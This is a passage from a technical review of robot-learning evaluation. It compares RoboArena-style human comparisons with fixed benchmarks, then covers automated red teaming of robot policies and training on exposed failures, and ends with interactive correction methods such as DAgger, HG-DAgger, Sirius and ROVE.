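Nguyen and colleagues ran about half of this experiment, without a fixed test for comparison. They repeatedly divided their sites into two groups and ranked the systems separately in each. On two types of robot, about 85% of pairs of systems ranked in the same order in both groups. On a cheap arm called the SO-101, the figure was 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Rankings from one set of sites can therefore carry over to others, but not reliably on every robot.

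A stable ranking also took many more comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues needed about 1,123 randomly sampled comparisons to put 90% of pairs of systems in the same order as their full data did, and 4,755 for 95%. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare cut the 1,123 to between 400 and 500. These figures are not directly comparable with the 100 comparisons in *RoboArena*, because the projects measured agreement differently and tested different controllers. Another likely reason for the difference is that the systems failed so often. If two systems each succeed 10% of the time, independently of each other, both fail in 81% of comparisons, and those comparisons add little to a ranking based on success.

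*RoboArena*'s 100 comparisons may also be weaker evidence than they seem. *AnyRank* (2026) uses *RoboArena*'s public data to check how well 20 separate evaluations per controller predict the final order. The correlation is high when the sample includes PG-Bin, which did badly at almost everything, but without PG-Bin the 20 evaluations predict the order of the other controllers poorly. A hundred comparisons among seven controllers give each one about 29 rollouts, not many more than 20.

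One weak controller can have a large effect on a correlation. Suppose one controller has an average score of 10 and six others have scores of 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. A test that scored the weak controller correctly but reversed the scores of the other six would still have a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores. Atreya and colleagues report both correlation and a measure that accounts for the gaps between misordered controllers, but the second measure would also penalize this test only slightly because the six scores are so close.

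Some fixed tests give results fairly similar to *RoboArena*'s. NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between the rankings on *RoboLab*, its simulated benchmark, and those on *RoboArena*. In one set of 420 trials per controller on *RoboLab*, π0-FAST succeeded 23.3% of the time, π0 6.4% and a controller of the same type as PG-Bin 5.7%. In another set, of 840 trials, π0 succeeded 1.9% of the time and the PG-Bin-type controller 2.7%, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. π0-FAST, the best of *RoboArena*'s original seven, is now 18th on NVIDIA's list.

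*MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, also ranks controller designs in a broadly similar order to *RoboArena*, with one disagreement in the middle. For this comparison, the researchers retrained the controllers on simulated data. When they tested the versions trained on real data in the simulation, success rates were too low to rank them. The agreement therefore applies to designs, and doesn't show that the simulation can rank a particular controller that somebody plans to use.

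*RoboColosseum* contains the clearest case of a fixed test ranking models differently from open comparisons. Alongside the open comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues tested the five vision-language-action models on five fixed tasks per robot, after training each model on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the test. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came first on the fixed tasks, with an average success rate of 84%, but last in the open comparisons. Across three types of robot, only 13 of 30 pairs of models were in the same order in both tests, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

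That 84% could badly mislead someone choosing a robot for varied places. But the open comparisons also differed in training, tasks and scoring method, so new surroundings may not be the only cause of the reversal.

Human evaluators find specific failures that nobody had planned to test for, and developers can act on these more easily than on a ranking. If large fixed tests can produce roughly the same ranking as evaluators do, finding these failures may be the more useful contribution.

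### Honest evaluators and other limits

Atreya and colleagues named several limits of their method. Because evaluators chose everything, the results could not isolate the effect of one factor, such as the camera angle. The experiment used only one type of arm, and no one had studied what would happen if evaluators gave random or deliberately misleading answers. Developers may also improve their ranking without improving their robots once the ranking becomes a target. Atreya and colleagues thought this was less likely in robotics for now, because controllers still performed so poorly.

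About a year later, the maintainers had a problem of this kind. *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, June 2026) reports that they had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation", partly thanks to reports from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a former organiser of a home-robot competition, adds that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete their assigned evaluations. The leaderboard now marks controllers that have few results.

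Unfinished evaluations are harmless if they happen at random, for example because a gripper breaks, but they distort the ranking if people abandon comparisons that are going badly for a controller they favour. Suppose a controller wins half its comparisons, and its developers drop half of those it is losing. Its recorded win rate rises from 50% to 67%, a gain of about 120 Elo points. Hiding the controllers' names only partly prevents this, since developers may recognise their own controller by how it moves.

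The way *RoboArena* recruits evaluators makes this more likely. Teams earn a credit for each comparison they run and can spend it on having their own controller tested, so many evaluators also have a controller in the comparisons. Paid operators, like those in *RoboColosseum*, cost money but have less reason to favour one system.

The network has nevertheless kept growing. Atreya and colleagues released recordings and verdicts in August 2025 and February 2026. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a data company's catalogue entry, lists 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 rollouts in a release dated 17 July. That is more than six times as many sessions as the original experiment had comparisons. Developers could use such data to retrain a controller on its failures or to train a reward model, but even if the data rank robots well, that does not show that either use would make them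 more robust.

### Searching for failures automatically

Every comparison takes a person's time, so researchers have also tried to automate the search for weaknesses. They call this red teaming, a military term for having one group play the enemy to find flaws in a plan. Karnik, Hong and Abhangi (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, applied the idea to robots that follow written instructions, and used language models in their early experiments.

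A language model can write instructions much faster than seven laboratories can, which could help find gaps like the one that the request to do nothing exposed. But changing the wording doesn't move the lamp, the table or the camera, so a search over instructions covers only part of what an evaluator can vary. Somebody also has to decide whether an owner might plausibly give the difficult instructions, because a controller that fails on a bizarre sentence may not need fixing.

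*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) addresses changed conditions rather than instructions. Human testers can cover only a limited range of possible problems, as earlier work on language models had found, so the method tries to predict how a controller will perform in changed conditions by running it only in normal ones. It uses an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those from normal runs, with a statistical guarantee limiting how often it raises a false alarm. If developers set the limit at 5%, for instance, it should flag no more than about one in 20 normal observations.

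That guarantee does not cover failures the detector misses. Unusual images also do not always make a robot fail. For example, Julian and colleagues' grasping robot worked just as well under household lamps as it had before. Such predictions can help developers choose which conditions to test first, but developers still need to run the robot in those conditions to find out whether it fails.

*RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the robot with a learned simulator that predicts the next camera image from the current image and the controller's action. The researchers started the simulator from the opening images of *RoboArena* evaluations, let eight controllers act inside it, and had the AI model GPT-4o score the results. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.970, so a single weak controller cannot explain the agreement. The evaluation took the equivalent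 of 100 hours of computing on one H100 processor.

*AnyRank* reports less success. It used a different learned simulator and 40 random scenes from an existing robot dataset, and the order of *RoboArena*'s controllers was again hard to predict once PG-Bin was left out. Both the simulator and the scenes differed from *RoboWorld*'s, so it isn't clear which made *RoboWorld* more successful. Even *RoboWorld*, which used software to run and score the tests, took its scenes and instructions from people who had stood in front of a robot and chosen what to ask it to do.

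## Does training on exposed failures help in conditions not yet seen?

Finding a failure does nothing for a robot until somebody trains on it. *RoboArena*'s evaluators found many failures, but the experiment ended with a ranking. To make robots sturdier in unfamiliar places, human testing needs a chain of three links:

1. Exposure: people find a condition in which the controller fails.
2. Repair: developers train the controller on that condition, and it gets better there.
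3. Carry-over: the controller also gets better in conditions that nobody has exposed.

If training on exposed failures fixed only those failures, people would have to find and fix every weakness separately, and they cannot test a robot in every kitchen. *VLAMotor* (2026), a system that generates corrected demonstrations of failed tasks, relies partly on the hope that training also helps in new conditions. The demonstrations should reduce the errors they correct, and they may help elsewhere because they come from varied tasks and settings.

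Training on exposed failures could plausibly help in unseen conditions if they cause failures for the same reason. Suppose the cup robot finds a saucer by looking for a bright edge on a pale counter. It would then have trouble on a black counter, on a dark tablecloth or in dim evening light. Training on the black counter might make it rely on the saucer's shape, which would help in all three cases. But it might instead learn a separate rule for black counters and still fail on the tablecloth. Either way, it would do well on the black counter, so testing it there can't show which it has learned.

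*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that, in videos generated by an AI model, a controller told to handle an unfamiliar object often went to a more familiar one instead. Training it on ten new objects might teach it to follow the instruction, which would help with any object, or might only make those ten objects familiar.

To tell these outcomes apart, developers can train on failures from conditions A, B and C, then test in D and E. Suppose success in A to C rises from 20% to 80%. If it also rises from 40% to 65% in D and E, the training has changed something that the conditions share. If it stays at 40% there, the repair works only in A to C. For a fair comparison, a second controller should get the same amount of extra data from ordinary conditions. D and E should also not be too similar to A, B and C. After training on black counters, for example,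 a dark brown counter is a much easier test than a lower table.

### Does training on a failure repair it?

People can expose weaknesses during training by trying to make the robot fail. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, asked 25 people to pull objects out of a simulated robot's gripper. After each successful grasp, the participant pressed a key to apply a force in one of six directions. The robot's reward was:

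- 0 if it failed to grasp the object
- 1 if it grasped the object and kept hold of it
- 1 − α if the participant pulled the object away, where α sets the penalty for losing it

The participants only made the robot lose the reward for grasps that did not hold, and never showed it a better grasp. Each person spent about ten minutes on one object. Duan and colleagues then tested the robot on the same object 50 times, with a random pull after each grasp. The table shows how often it kept hold.

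| Object | No opponent | Simulated opponent | Human opponent (average of five people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4% | 38% | 40% |
| T-shape | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Stick | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| Average | 26% | 47% | 47% |

Most of the gain came from the bottle and the stick, which the robot could lift without a firm grip. The two nuts had curved parts that gave a firm grip, and the robot found these by chance even without an opponent. On average, people did no better than the simulated opponent, a second network that learned which pulls worked. In a further run with all five objects in random positions, one of the researchers acted as the opponent. The robot then kept hold 34% of the time, compared with 22% after training with the simulated opponent, but this result comes from one person and one run.

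These results support repair only. The objects were the same in training and testing, and the disturbances were of the same kind.

A person can correct only so many mistakes, so Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, used software to multiply the corrections. They gave a simulated robot slightly wrong information about where things were. In one task, the coffee machine stood 2 to 4 cm from its reported position. A person took over in ten attempts and steered the arm to the right place. The software then repeated four steps:

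1. Set up a new layout with a new position error.
2. Run the controller until it makes contact in the wrong place.
3. Shift one of the human recoveries to fit the object's true position, and play it back.
4. Keep the result only if the task succeeds.

Training on 1,000 of these generated recoveries raised success on the coffee task from 2% to 80%. The ten human corrections alone raised it to 10%. Success reached only 42% when the software reused the original mistakes in step 2 instead of letting the controller make new ones.

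Generated corrections helped less than the same number of human corrections. On an assembly task, 100 generated corrections gave 24% success and 100 human corrections gave 46%. But 1,000 corrections generated from ten human ones gave 70%. The ten took a person under four minutes to provide, while the 100 took half an hour.

These percentages are probably a little high. Hoque and colleagues tested about 40 saved versions of each controller and reported the best result. The controller also received the object's true position on first contact, in place of a sense of touch. However, a vaguer signal lowered success on the assembly task only from 70% to 66%.

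The tests used new layouts and position errors, but these came from the same ranges as those in training. The repair therefore covered mistakes similar to the original ten. Testing whether it carries over further would require a different kind of fault, such as a tilted coffee machine.

Part of a repair's benefit can come simply from having more data. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compares targeted with untargeted data for a robot that navigates indoors. The researchers sorted the robot's failures into types and used these to find risky places, such as those with blank walls or thin objects. Adding 40,000 training samples from risky places cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected evenly cut it to 34%, so extra data without targeting would have given 12 of the 28 percentage points of improvement.

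### Does the repair carry over?

*Predictive Red Teaming* most directly tests whether training on exposed failures helps in other conditions. Its grasping controller succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut that to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Of twelve changes, the software predicted that blue lighting, a blue table background and the new table height would reduce success the most. The researchers collected about 100 demonstrations in each of these three conditions and trained the controller further on a mixture of old and new data.

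The controller's success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in the three conditions where the researchers had collected new data. It also rose by a factor of two to five under red and green lighting and on red and green backgrounds, where they had collected none.

But red light is a similar condition to blue light. All four held-out conditions were changes of colour, so the experiment does not show whether the same training would help with a moved camera or an unfamiliar gripper. It is also hard to tell from the multiples how reliable the robot became. A fivefold rise is possible only from a success rate of 20% or less, and a doubling could mean going from 10% to 20%.

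The experiment also had no comparison controller trained on 300 extra demonstrations from ordinary conditions. Success in ordinary conditions rose as well, which suggests that some of the gain came from extra data or longer training. The conditions came from software predictions, so the result is not evidence about human testers.

Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, held out conditions that differed more from the training ones. Their robot plans by predicting what each of its skills will do, such as whether a push will leave one object touching another. When the outcome doesn't match the prediction, the robot builds a rough copy of the scene in simulation. Software then generates 20 variants that keep the relations between the objects, such as which ones are inside a box. For each variant, the software picks an action whose predicted outcome is uncertain, because those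 examples should improve the predictions most.

On a simulated tabletop task, training on the 20 variants raised success from 11% to 86%. Adding 2,000 untargeted examples raised it only to 16%, so here the choice of data mattered far more than the amount.

The researchers tested whether the gains carried over to new conditions on a different task, moving several objects at once. The training scenes had three objects, and the success rate with three was 87%. It fell to 81% with five objects and 71% with seven, and was 83% and 85% from two new camera positions. Two other ways of generating the variants gave 18% and 23% with seven objects. However, the comparison left out the unrepaired model, so it doesn't show how much of the 71% came from the repair.

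*Fail2Progress* also differs from the cup robot in that it trained the model used for planning and left the motor skills unchanged. The planning model works from 3D points, so a moved camera may affect it less than it would affect a controller that works from pictures. The robot also detected its own failures without a human evaluator.

A person can also create difficulties while someone else demonstrates the task. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person steered a robot towards a piece of fruit while another moved the fruit, shifted the plate or changed the instruction. At the hardest table height, a controller trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 13% for one trained on a similar amount of undisturbed data. But only the disturbed demonstrations included different table heights, so this result mainly shows the value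 of training at different heights.

Huang, Liao and colleagues also held out one task, putting a kiwi on a plate. Both controllers succeeded ten times out of ten when the fruit was near the middle of a normal-height table, so the task was too easy to show a difference between them. Blacking out one camera was a better test, because neither set of demonstrations included it. The controller trained with disturbances then succeeded 55% of the time, and the other never did. But the other controller had also failed every time the fruit was away from the middle of the table with all cameras working, so its failures may have little to do with the cameras. The team also reports that the controller trained with disturbances did better on tablecloths, which no demonstration had included, but gives no figures.

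*Failing Forward* (2026) gives some further support from simulation. Adding corrected failures to successful demonstrations helped a controller avoid mistakes and recover from them, both in the conditions it had trained on and in new ones.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering the full chain, and its results are less encouraging. The researchers scored 2,331 attempts by a real robot arm at three tasks, at about a minute each, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's position. They then added demonstrations at chosen points in this range and measured how the scores changed.

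The points with the worst scores were not the best places to add demonstrations. Some regions were harder to improve than others, and at some points the scores fell despite the extra training. Liao and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a low score whether a region is hard to learn or new demonstrations have little influence there. The difference matters to a developer choosing where to collect data.

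Collecting demonstrations where the robot fails most is a sensible way to repair known failures, but the demonstrations that repair them fastest may not be the ones that help most elsewhere. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a controller that was nearly perfect from most starting positions, with a small region causing almost all its failures. The researchers therefore return to known failures first, then spread the remaining attempts over less explored positions to look for new ones.

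No study appears to have used human evaluators to expose failures on a real robot, trained a controller on those failures, and then compared it, in conditions nobody had tested before, with a controller trained on the same amount of other data. Even Liao and colleagues had already scored every point in their range before adding demonstrations, and the points differed only in the same three factors. It is therefore plausible that training on failures found by human testers helps in new surroundings, but the evidence so far is indirect.

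### What is a repair worth?

The gain in overall success from a repair depends on how often the condition comes up. If a condition makes up 2% of use and training cuts its failure rate from 80% to 20%, the gain is

0.02 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

Training on exposed failures can prevent more failures in related conditions it did not cover than in the conditions it was meant to fix. If the same training cuts the failure rate from 40% to 30% in related conditions that make up 20% of use, the overall failure rate falls by another 2 percentage points.

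A repair like this is easy to detect by testing in the repaired condition, but much harder to detect in overall use. By the usual formula for comparing two controllers, detecting a change from 20% to 80% success takes about seven attempts with each, although the formula is rough for such small numbers. Detecting a rise from 90% to 91.2% in ordinary use takes about 9,300 attempts with each. A similarly small harm would be just as hard to detect. If the new training raised failures by about 1.2 points in the other 98% of use, it would cancel the benefit, and a developer who tested only the repaired condition would miss this.

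The average can be badly misleading when a failure is rare but dangerous. Suppose a child's hand is near the cup in one attempt in 1,000, and the robot hits the hand in 20% of those attempts. A repair that cuts this to 2% raises overall success by less than 0.02 percentage points. But if the robot handles 50 cups a day, the repair reduces these collisions from three or four a year to about one every three years.

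Open-ended testing could easily miss this condition. If it came up at random in one scene in 1,000, a set of 612 scenes would have only a 46% chance of including it. Someone has to set it up deliberately, with a dummy hand. About 150 attempts without a collision would then show with reasonable confidence that the collision rate is below 2%.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for finding failures before a robot goes into use, classifies them as missed grasps, lost grips, collisions or timeouts. It counts timeouts only as poor performance but treats collisions as safety violations, with zero tolerance. A repair that turned ten timeouts into nine successes and one collision would therefore be unacceptable, even though it raised the success rate.

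### Repairs that damage earlier skills

Training a network on new examples can overwrite what it learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training a new controller from scratch avoids this, but the new controller may still lack any skill missing from its data. Hoque and colleagues trained separate controllers on different data for a task in which a robot picks up a nut by its handle and puts it on a peg. The handle could be on either of two sides, and the robot received the same information about the nut in both cases.

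| Training data | Handle on original side | Handle on other side |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with the original side | 100% | 0% |
| The same, plus ten human corrections | 100% | 6% |
| Demonstrations with the other side only | 0% | 100% |
| Demonstrations with both sides | 64% | 60% |
| Original demonstrations plus 1,000 generated corrections | 92% | 88% |

The controller trained only on the other side succeeded in every test there but never on the original side, which its training data did not include. A developer who tested only the other side would miss this failure. Training on demonstrations of both sides didn't solve the problem, because the controller could only guess which side the handle was on. The controller trained on generated corrections had also learned to try the opposite side when a wrong guess left its gripper closed on nothing. Its success rate on the original side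 was 8 percentage points lower than that of the controller trained on the original demonstrations alone, but that difference is four failures in 50 attempts and could be due to chance.

Researchers usually guard against forgetting by keeping some of the old data in the training mixture. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, 80% of each training batch came from the original data. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), which repeatedly trains controllers on their own failures, uses equal parts original demonstrations and accumulated failure experience to limit forgetting. But this protects only the skills covered by the old data in the mixture. If the robot learned to cope with a low table in an earlier round of repairs, the demonstrations from that round have to stay in the mixture too.

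Developers can also rerun old failures after each round of training, as programmers do with bugs they have fixed. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) proposes a store of failures for this purpose. Each record would include the type of failure, the step at which it happened, the model version and whether developers have already used the failure for retraining. From that last entry, developers could tell which failures can still test whether training carries over to unseen conditions and which can only test whether a repair has lasted.

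## What do human corrections during operation teach a controller?

Corrections come from a person who takes over while the robot is still working, whereas most of the repairs described so far used new data collected after the robot had failed. The argument for collecting corrections comes from an analysis of how errors build up when a controller copies an expert.

### Why copying gets worse as tasks get longer

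Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound for imitation learning. Suppose that a task takes T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. In the states that the expert visited, the controller picks a wrong action with probability ε. A bound on its extra cost, compared with the expert's, follows in three steps:

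1. Until the controller goes wrong, it stays in states that the demonstrations cover. The chance that its first mistake comes at any given step is therefore about ε at most.
2. The mistake may take it into a state that the demonstrations don't cover. In the worst case it gets everything wrong from then on, which costs up to T.
3. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most T × ε × T = T²ε.

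For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which is equivalent to getting every step wrong, so in this case it guarantees nothing. But a robot that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers spends only about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average.

Longer tasks make the problem much worse. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the number of steps the same robot spends off course, from about 5 to about 19.

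### Labelling the states that a controller reaches

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a controller learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The controller attempts the task and drifts into whatever states its errors lead to.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. These labels join all the earlier data, a new controller learns from the whole collection, and the next round starts at step 2.

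The training data come to resemble the states that the controller reaches. Let ε now be its error rate in those states, so that it makes Tε mistakes on average over T steps. Suppose that one wrong action raises the total cost by at most u if the expert takes every action after it. The controller's extra cost is then at most uTε on average. If the cup robot's hand stops too far to the left, an expert could bring it back within a few steps, so u is small.

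| | Copying demonstrations | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| States to which ε refers | Those the expert visited | Those the controller visits |
| Bound on extra cost | T²ε | uTε |
| With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 5 | 100 | 5 |
| With T = 200, ε = 0.01, u = 5 | 400 (more than the maximum of 200) | 10 |

The table uses 0.01 for both error rates, which favours DAgger, because a controller that errs 1% of the time in demonstrated states may err more often in the wider range of states it reaches on its own. But with T = 100 and u = 5, DAgger's bound reaches 100 only if the error rate in the controller's own states is 20%, well above the 1% in the table.

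The advantage disappears when nobody can undo a mistake. If the robot drops a cup and the cup breaks, even an expert can't finish the task, so one wrong action can add as much as T to the total loss. Replacing u with T turns uTε back into T²ε.

The full theorem for DAgger also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the error that training minimises to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Large neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, so for a vision-language-action model the bounds give a reason to expect corrections to help but don't guarantee it.

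Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, a person supplied the steering for a track that floats in space. A controller that only copied the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A controller that only copied the expert often got stuck against an obstacle, because the demonstrations contained no jumps from that position. DAgger's controllers got into the same position in early rounds, the expert labeled it, and they learned to get out.

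The kart learned and raced on a single track, and the bounds also assume a fixed setting. Both results therefore support using corrections to counter drift that the controller itself causes, but corrections prepare it for changed surroundings only if the surroundings vary while people are correcting it.

Corrections made in one place might still help indirectly in another. If dim light makes the robot's hand stop a centimetre too far left, a controller that has learned to recover from that position may succeed, provided it can recognise the position in dim light.

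### Letting the person decide when to take over

In DAgger, people have to give the right action while the learner is in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is hard for a driver. If the car ignores the person's steering, the person can't feel what each movement does. Some versions of DAgger toss a weighted coin at every time step to decide whose command the car follows. This makes the steering seem to lag, and people change how they drive.

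In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, the controller drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety without interruption, and hands control back. HG-DAgger adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, both in a simulator and with a real car and simulated obstacles. Every method started from a controller trained on 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the rates of collision and of leaving the road fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with ordinary DAgger or plain copying. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the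 human labels worse.

The simulated tests used eight random obstacle layouts, which were new but of a familiar kind. The controller received distances and speeds, not camera images, so a change of light or scenery could not have affected it.

DAgger's bound assumes that the expert labels every state the controller reaches, but HG-DAgger collects no labels when the controller drifts slowly and the supervisor doesn't notice. Kelly and colleagues add that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react to it quickly.

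Researchers trained several networks and recorded how much the networks disagreed each time a person took over, to estimate where the finished controller would be unreliable. They used the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers as a warning threshold. A record of when people lost confidence can therefore be useful apart from the driving they did afterwards.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2024) also uses the timing of takeovers, but for training. Its system, Sirius, runs a robot arm under human supervision and retrains the arm's controller on everything it records. Sirius sorts the recordings into four types and changes how much each counts in training. Corrections make up half of the training mixture because they show what to do at difficult points. The robot's actions just before a takeover probably include the mistake that prompted it. The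 supervisor took about two seconds to react, so Sirius discards the last 15 actions before each takeover.

Each type's weight is its desired share of the training mixture divided by its actual share of the data. The actual shares below are invented for illustration.

| Type of recording | Share of data | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot working alone | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
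| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Human correction | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of deployment and training on four tasks: assembling a nut and hanging up a tool in simulation, and inserting gears and packing coffee pods on a real robot. Each round lasted until the corrections amounted to a third of the original demonstrations. With a person ready to step in, every task was eventually completed. Working alone, the final controllers outperformed those from the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. Success fell when the weighting ignored any of the special types.

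The real-robot figures come from one training run per method, with 32 attempts by the most promising of five saved versions. The results show that the controllers improved on the tasks people had been supervising, which is what a factory would want first. They don't show how well the controllers would work at a different workbench.

Sirius also needed a rule for deleting old recordings when its memory was full. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first worked best. With this rule and 15% of the full memory, the controller did at least as well as one that kept every recording. Runs that needed help seem to have been more useful than smooth ones, as the analysis of drift would suggest.

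### How good are the corrections?

Sirius gives corrections more weight than any other data, and HG-DAgger copies them as expert actions, so both depend on people correcting well. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do in *Q-OIL*, with eight participants experienced in operating robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 40,000 time steps under human control.

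To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a reference controller by reinforcement learning, together with a function that estimates how good each action is in a given state. By these estimates, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

Corrections were also worse than demonstrations. The researchers estimated how long the robot would need to reach the goal after each action, then divided that by the estimate for the best available action. The ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

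These figures probably understate somewhat how well people can correct the robot. The judge is a learned function and may be less accurate in the unusual states where people step in. It may also undervalue a sound plan that differs from its own, such as grasping an object from the other side. Participants steered with a hand-held controller that could not rotate the gripper and watched two camera views on a screen, so a better interface might have produced better corrections.

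In the same data, participants usually intervened after progress had stalled for a while, and seldom because of a single bad action. This supports discarding the moments before a takeover, as Sirius does, but it also suggests that the right amount to discard varies. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the interventions in held-out data, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, so the timing of interventions remains hard to predict.

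Teegavarapu and colleagues' method uses corrections to guide exploration. The controller learns mainly by trial and error and receives a small bonus for the actions people took. The method keeps this bonus from spreading to the actions just before a takeover, because the robot could otherwise learn to get into trouble so that a person takes over. On a real two-armed robot putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts. A similar method that copied corrections without the bonus never completed the task. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the two methods scored 70% and 30%, with ten attempts each.

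In simulation, the researchers also varied the quality of an artificial supervisor. HG-DAgger was competitive with the other methods when the supervisor was perfect but fell behind as the supervisor got worse. Copying every correction is therefore reasonable if the corrections are very good. These tests varied the starting positions but not the tasks or surroundings, so they measure how fast a robot learns rather than how well its skills transfer.

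Corrections may be especially poor on humanoid robots, where the operator has to control a whole body and two many-jointed hands. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes operators who hesitate or pull their hands back just after taking over, because their posture doesn't match the robot's. On both of its tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, a controller trained with HG-DAgger did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and it had often learned the operators' hesitation.

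ROVE divides each intervention into an adaptation phase, in which the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery phase, in which the task moves forward again. The reward is −1 for every step, with an extra penalty of −500 at the end of the adaptation phase. If the operator needs 100 more steps after that, the total reward from the start of the recovery phase is about −100, while the total from any point before the penalty is below −600. Hesitant actions therefore score badly even when the operator eventually succeeds.

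A second network, the critic, learns to predict these totals from the camera image and the instruction. An ordinary average would be too pessimistic, because the data contain many failures and clumsy recoveries. ROVE therefore gives more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted. If two equally common outcomes score −100 and −600, their average is −350. Counting the better one nine times as much, a factor chosen only for illustration, raises the prediction to −150, closer to what a good recovery can achieve. The critic also learns from videos of people doing the tasks themselves, which contain more recoveries than the robot's own recordings.

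The controller then trains on all the actions, each marked by whether the critic rated it as progress. Amin and colleagues trained their π*0.6 controller with a related method. Over three rounds of robot attempts and human interventions, ROVE raised success from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. It also beat a method that filtered the data and copied what remained, so poor recordings seem to have some value as examples of what to avoid. The gains were measured on the same two tasks on which people had intervened.

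Another solution is to help people make better corrections. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a two-armed robot whose hands have 21 joints each. When an operator takes over in the usual way, the robot's hand jumps to match the operator's current hand pose and may drop what it is holding. In the new system, the fingers follow only the movements the operator makes after taking over, which cut the jump by 99.8% on one task.

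Li and colleagues also compared corrections with an equal amount of new demonstrations. The starting controller had learned from 20 hours of demonstrations of three long tasks, such as taking apart an assembly with an electric drill. One version was then trained on another hour of demonstrations, and others on an hour of recordings with corrections, all on the same schedule. The researchers reported that the versions trained with corrections completed more of the tasks' stages, by 19% on average. Small adjustments made while the controller kept running generally worked better than full takeovers, possibly because the adjustments kept the robot closer to the states it would reach by itself.

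Each version had only ten attempts per task, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An hour of corrections also includes stretches in which the robot works alone and the operator only watches, so the human effort isn't quite comparable. But the comparison suggests that HG-DAgger's poor results in *ROVE* are not inevitable for robots with complex hands, because a good interface can make corrections worth copying.

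### Do corrections carry over to new conditions?

Most of these studies tested robots on the tasks and in the kind of setting where people had corrected them. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates corrected from uncorrected positions, though only on a small scale. Its robot arm learned to move a cube, pour, turn a cup upright and insert a part from eight demonstrations of each task. When the arm was about to fail, a person held down a button on a virtual-reality controller and nudged it. The nudge was added to the robot's own motion and faded out after the person let go.

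FlowCorrect leaves the original controller unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A second small network, the gate, uses the current observation to determine whether the addition acts, which is meant to limit changes to situations like those in which a person intervened. For each task, the researchers corrected the controller at three difficult object positions inside the area covered by the demonstrations and under one condition outside it. They collected ten corrected attempts for each, plus five recordings of ordinary successes. For comparison, they retrained the whole controller on the same new data.

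| Test, averaged over four tasks | Original controller | FlowCorrect | Whole controller retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult positions, corrected | 3.3% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Condition outside the demonstrations, corrected | 0% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| 30 positions across the demonstrated area | 49.8% | 65.0% | 57.5% |

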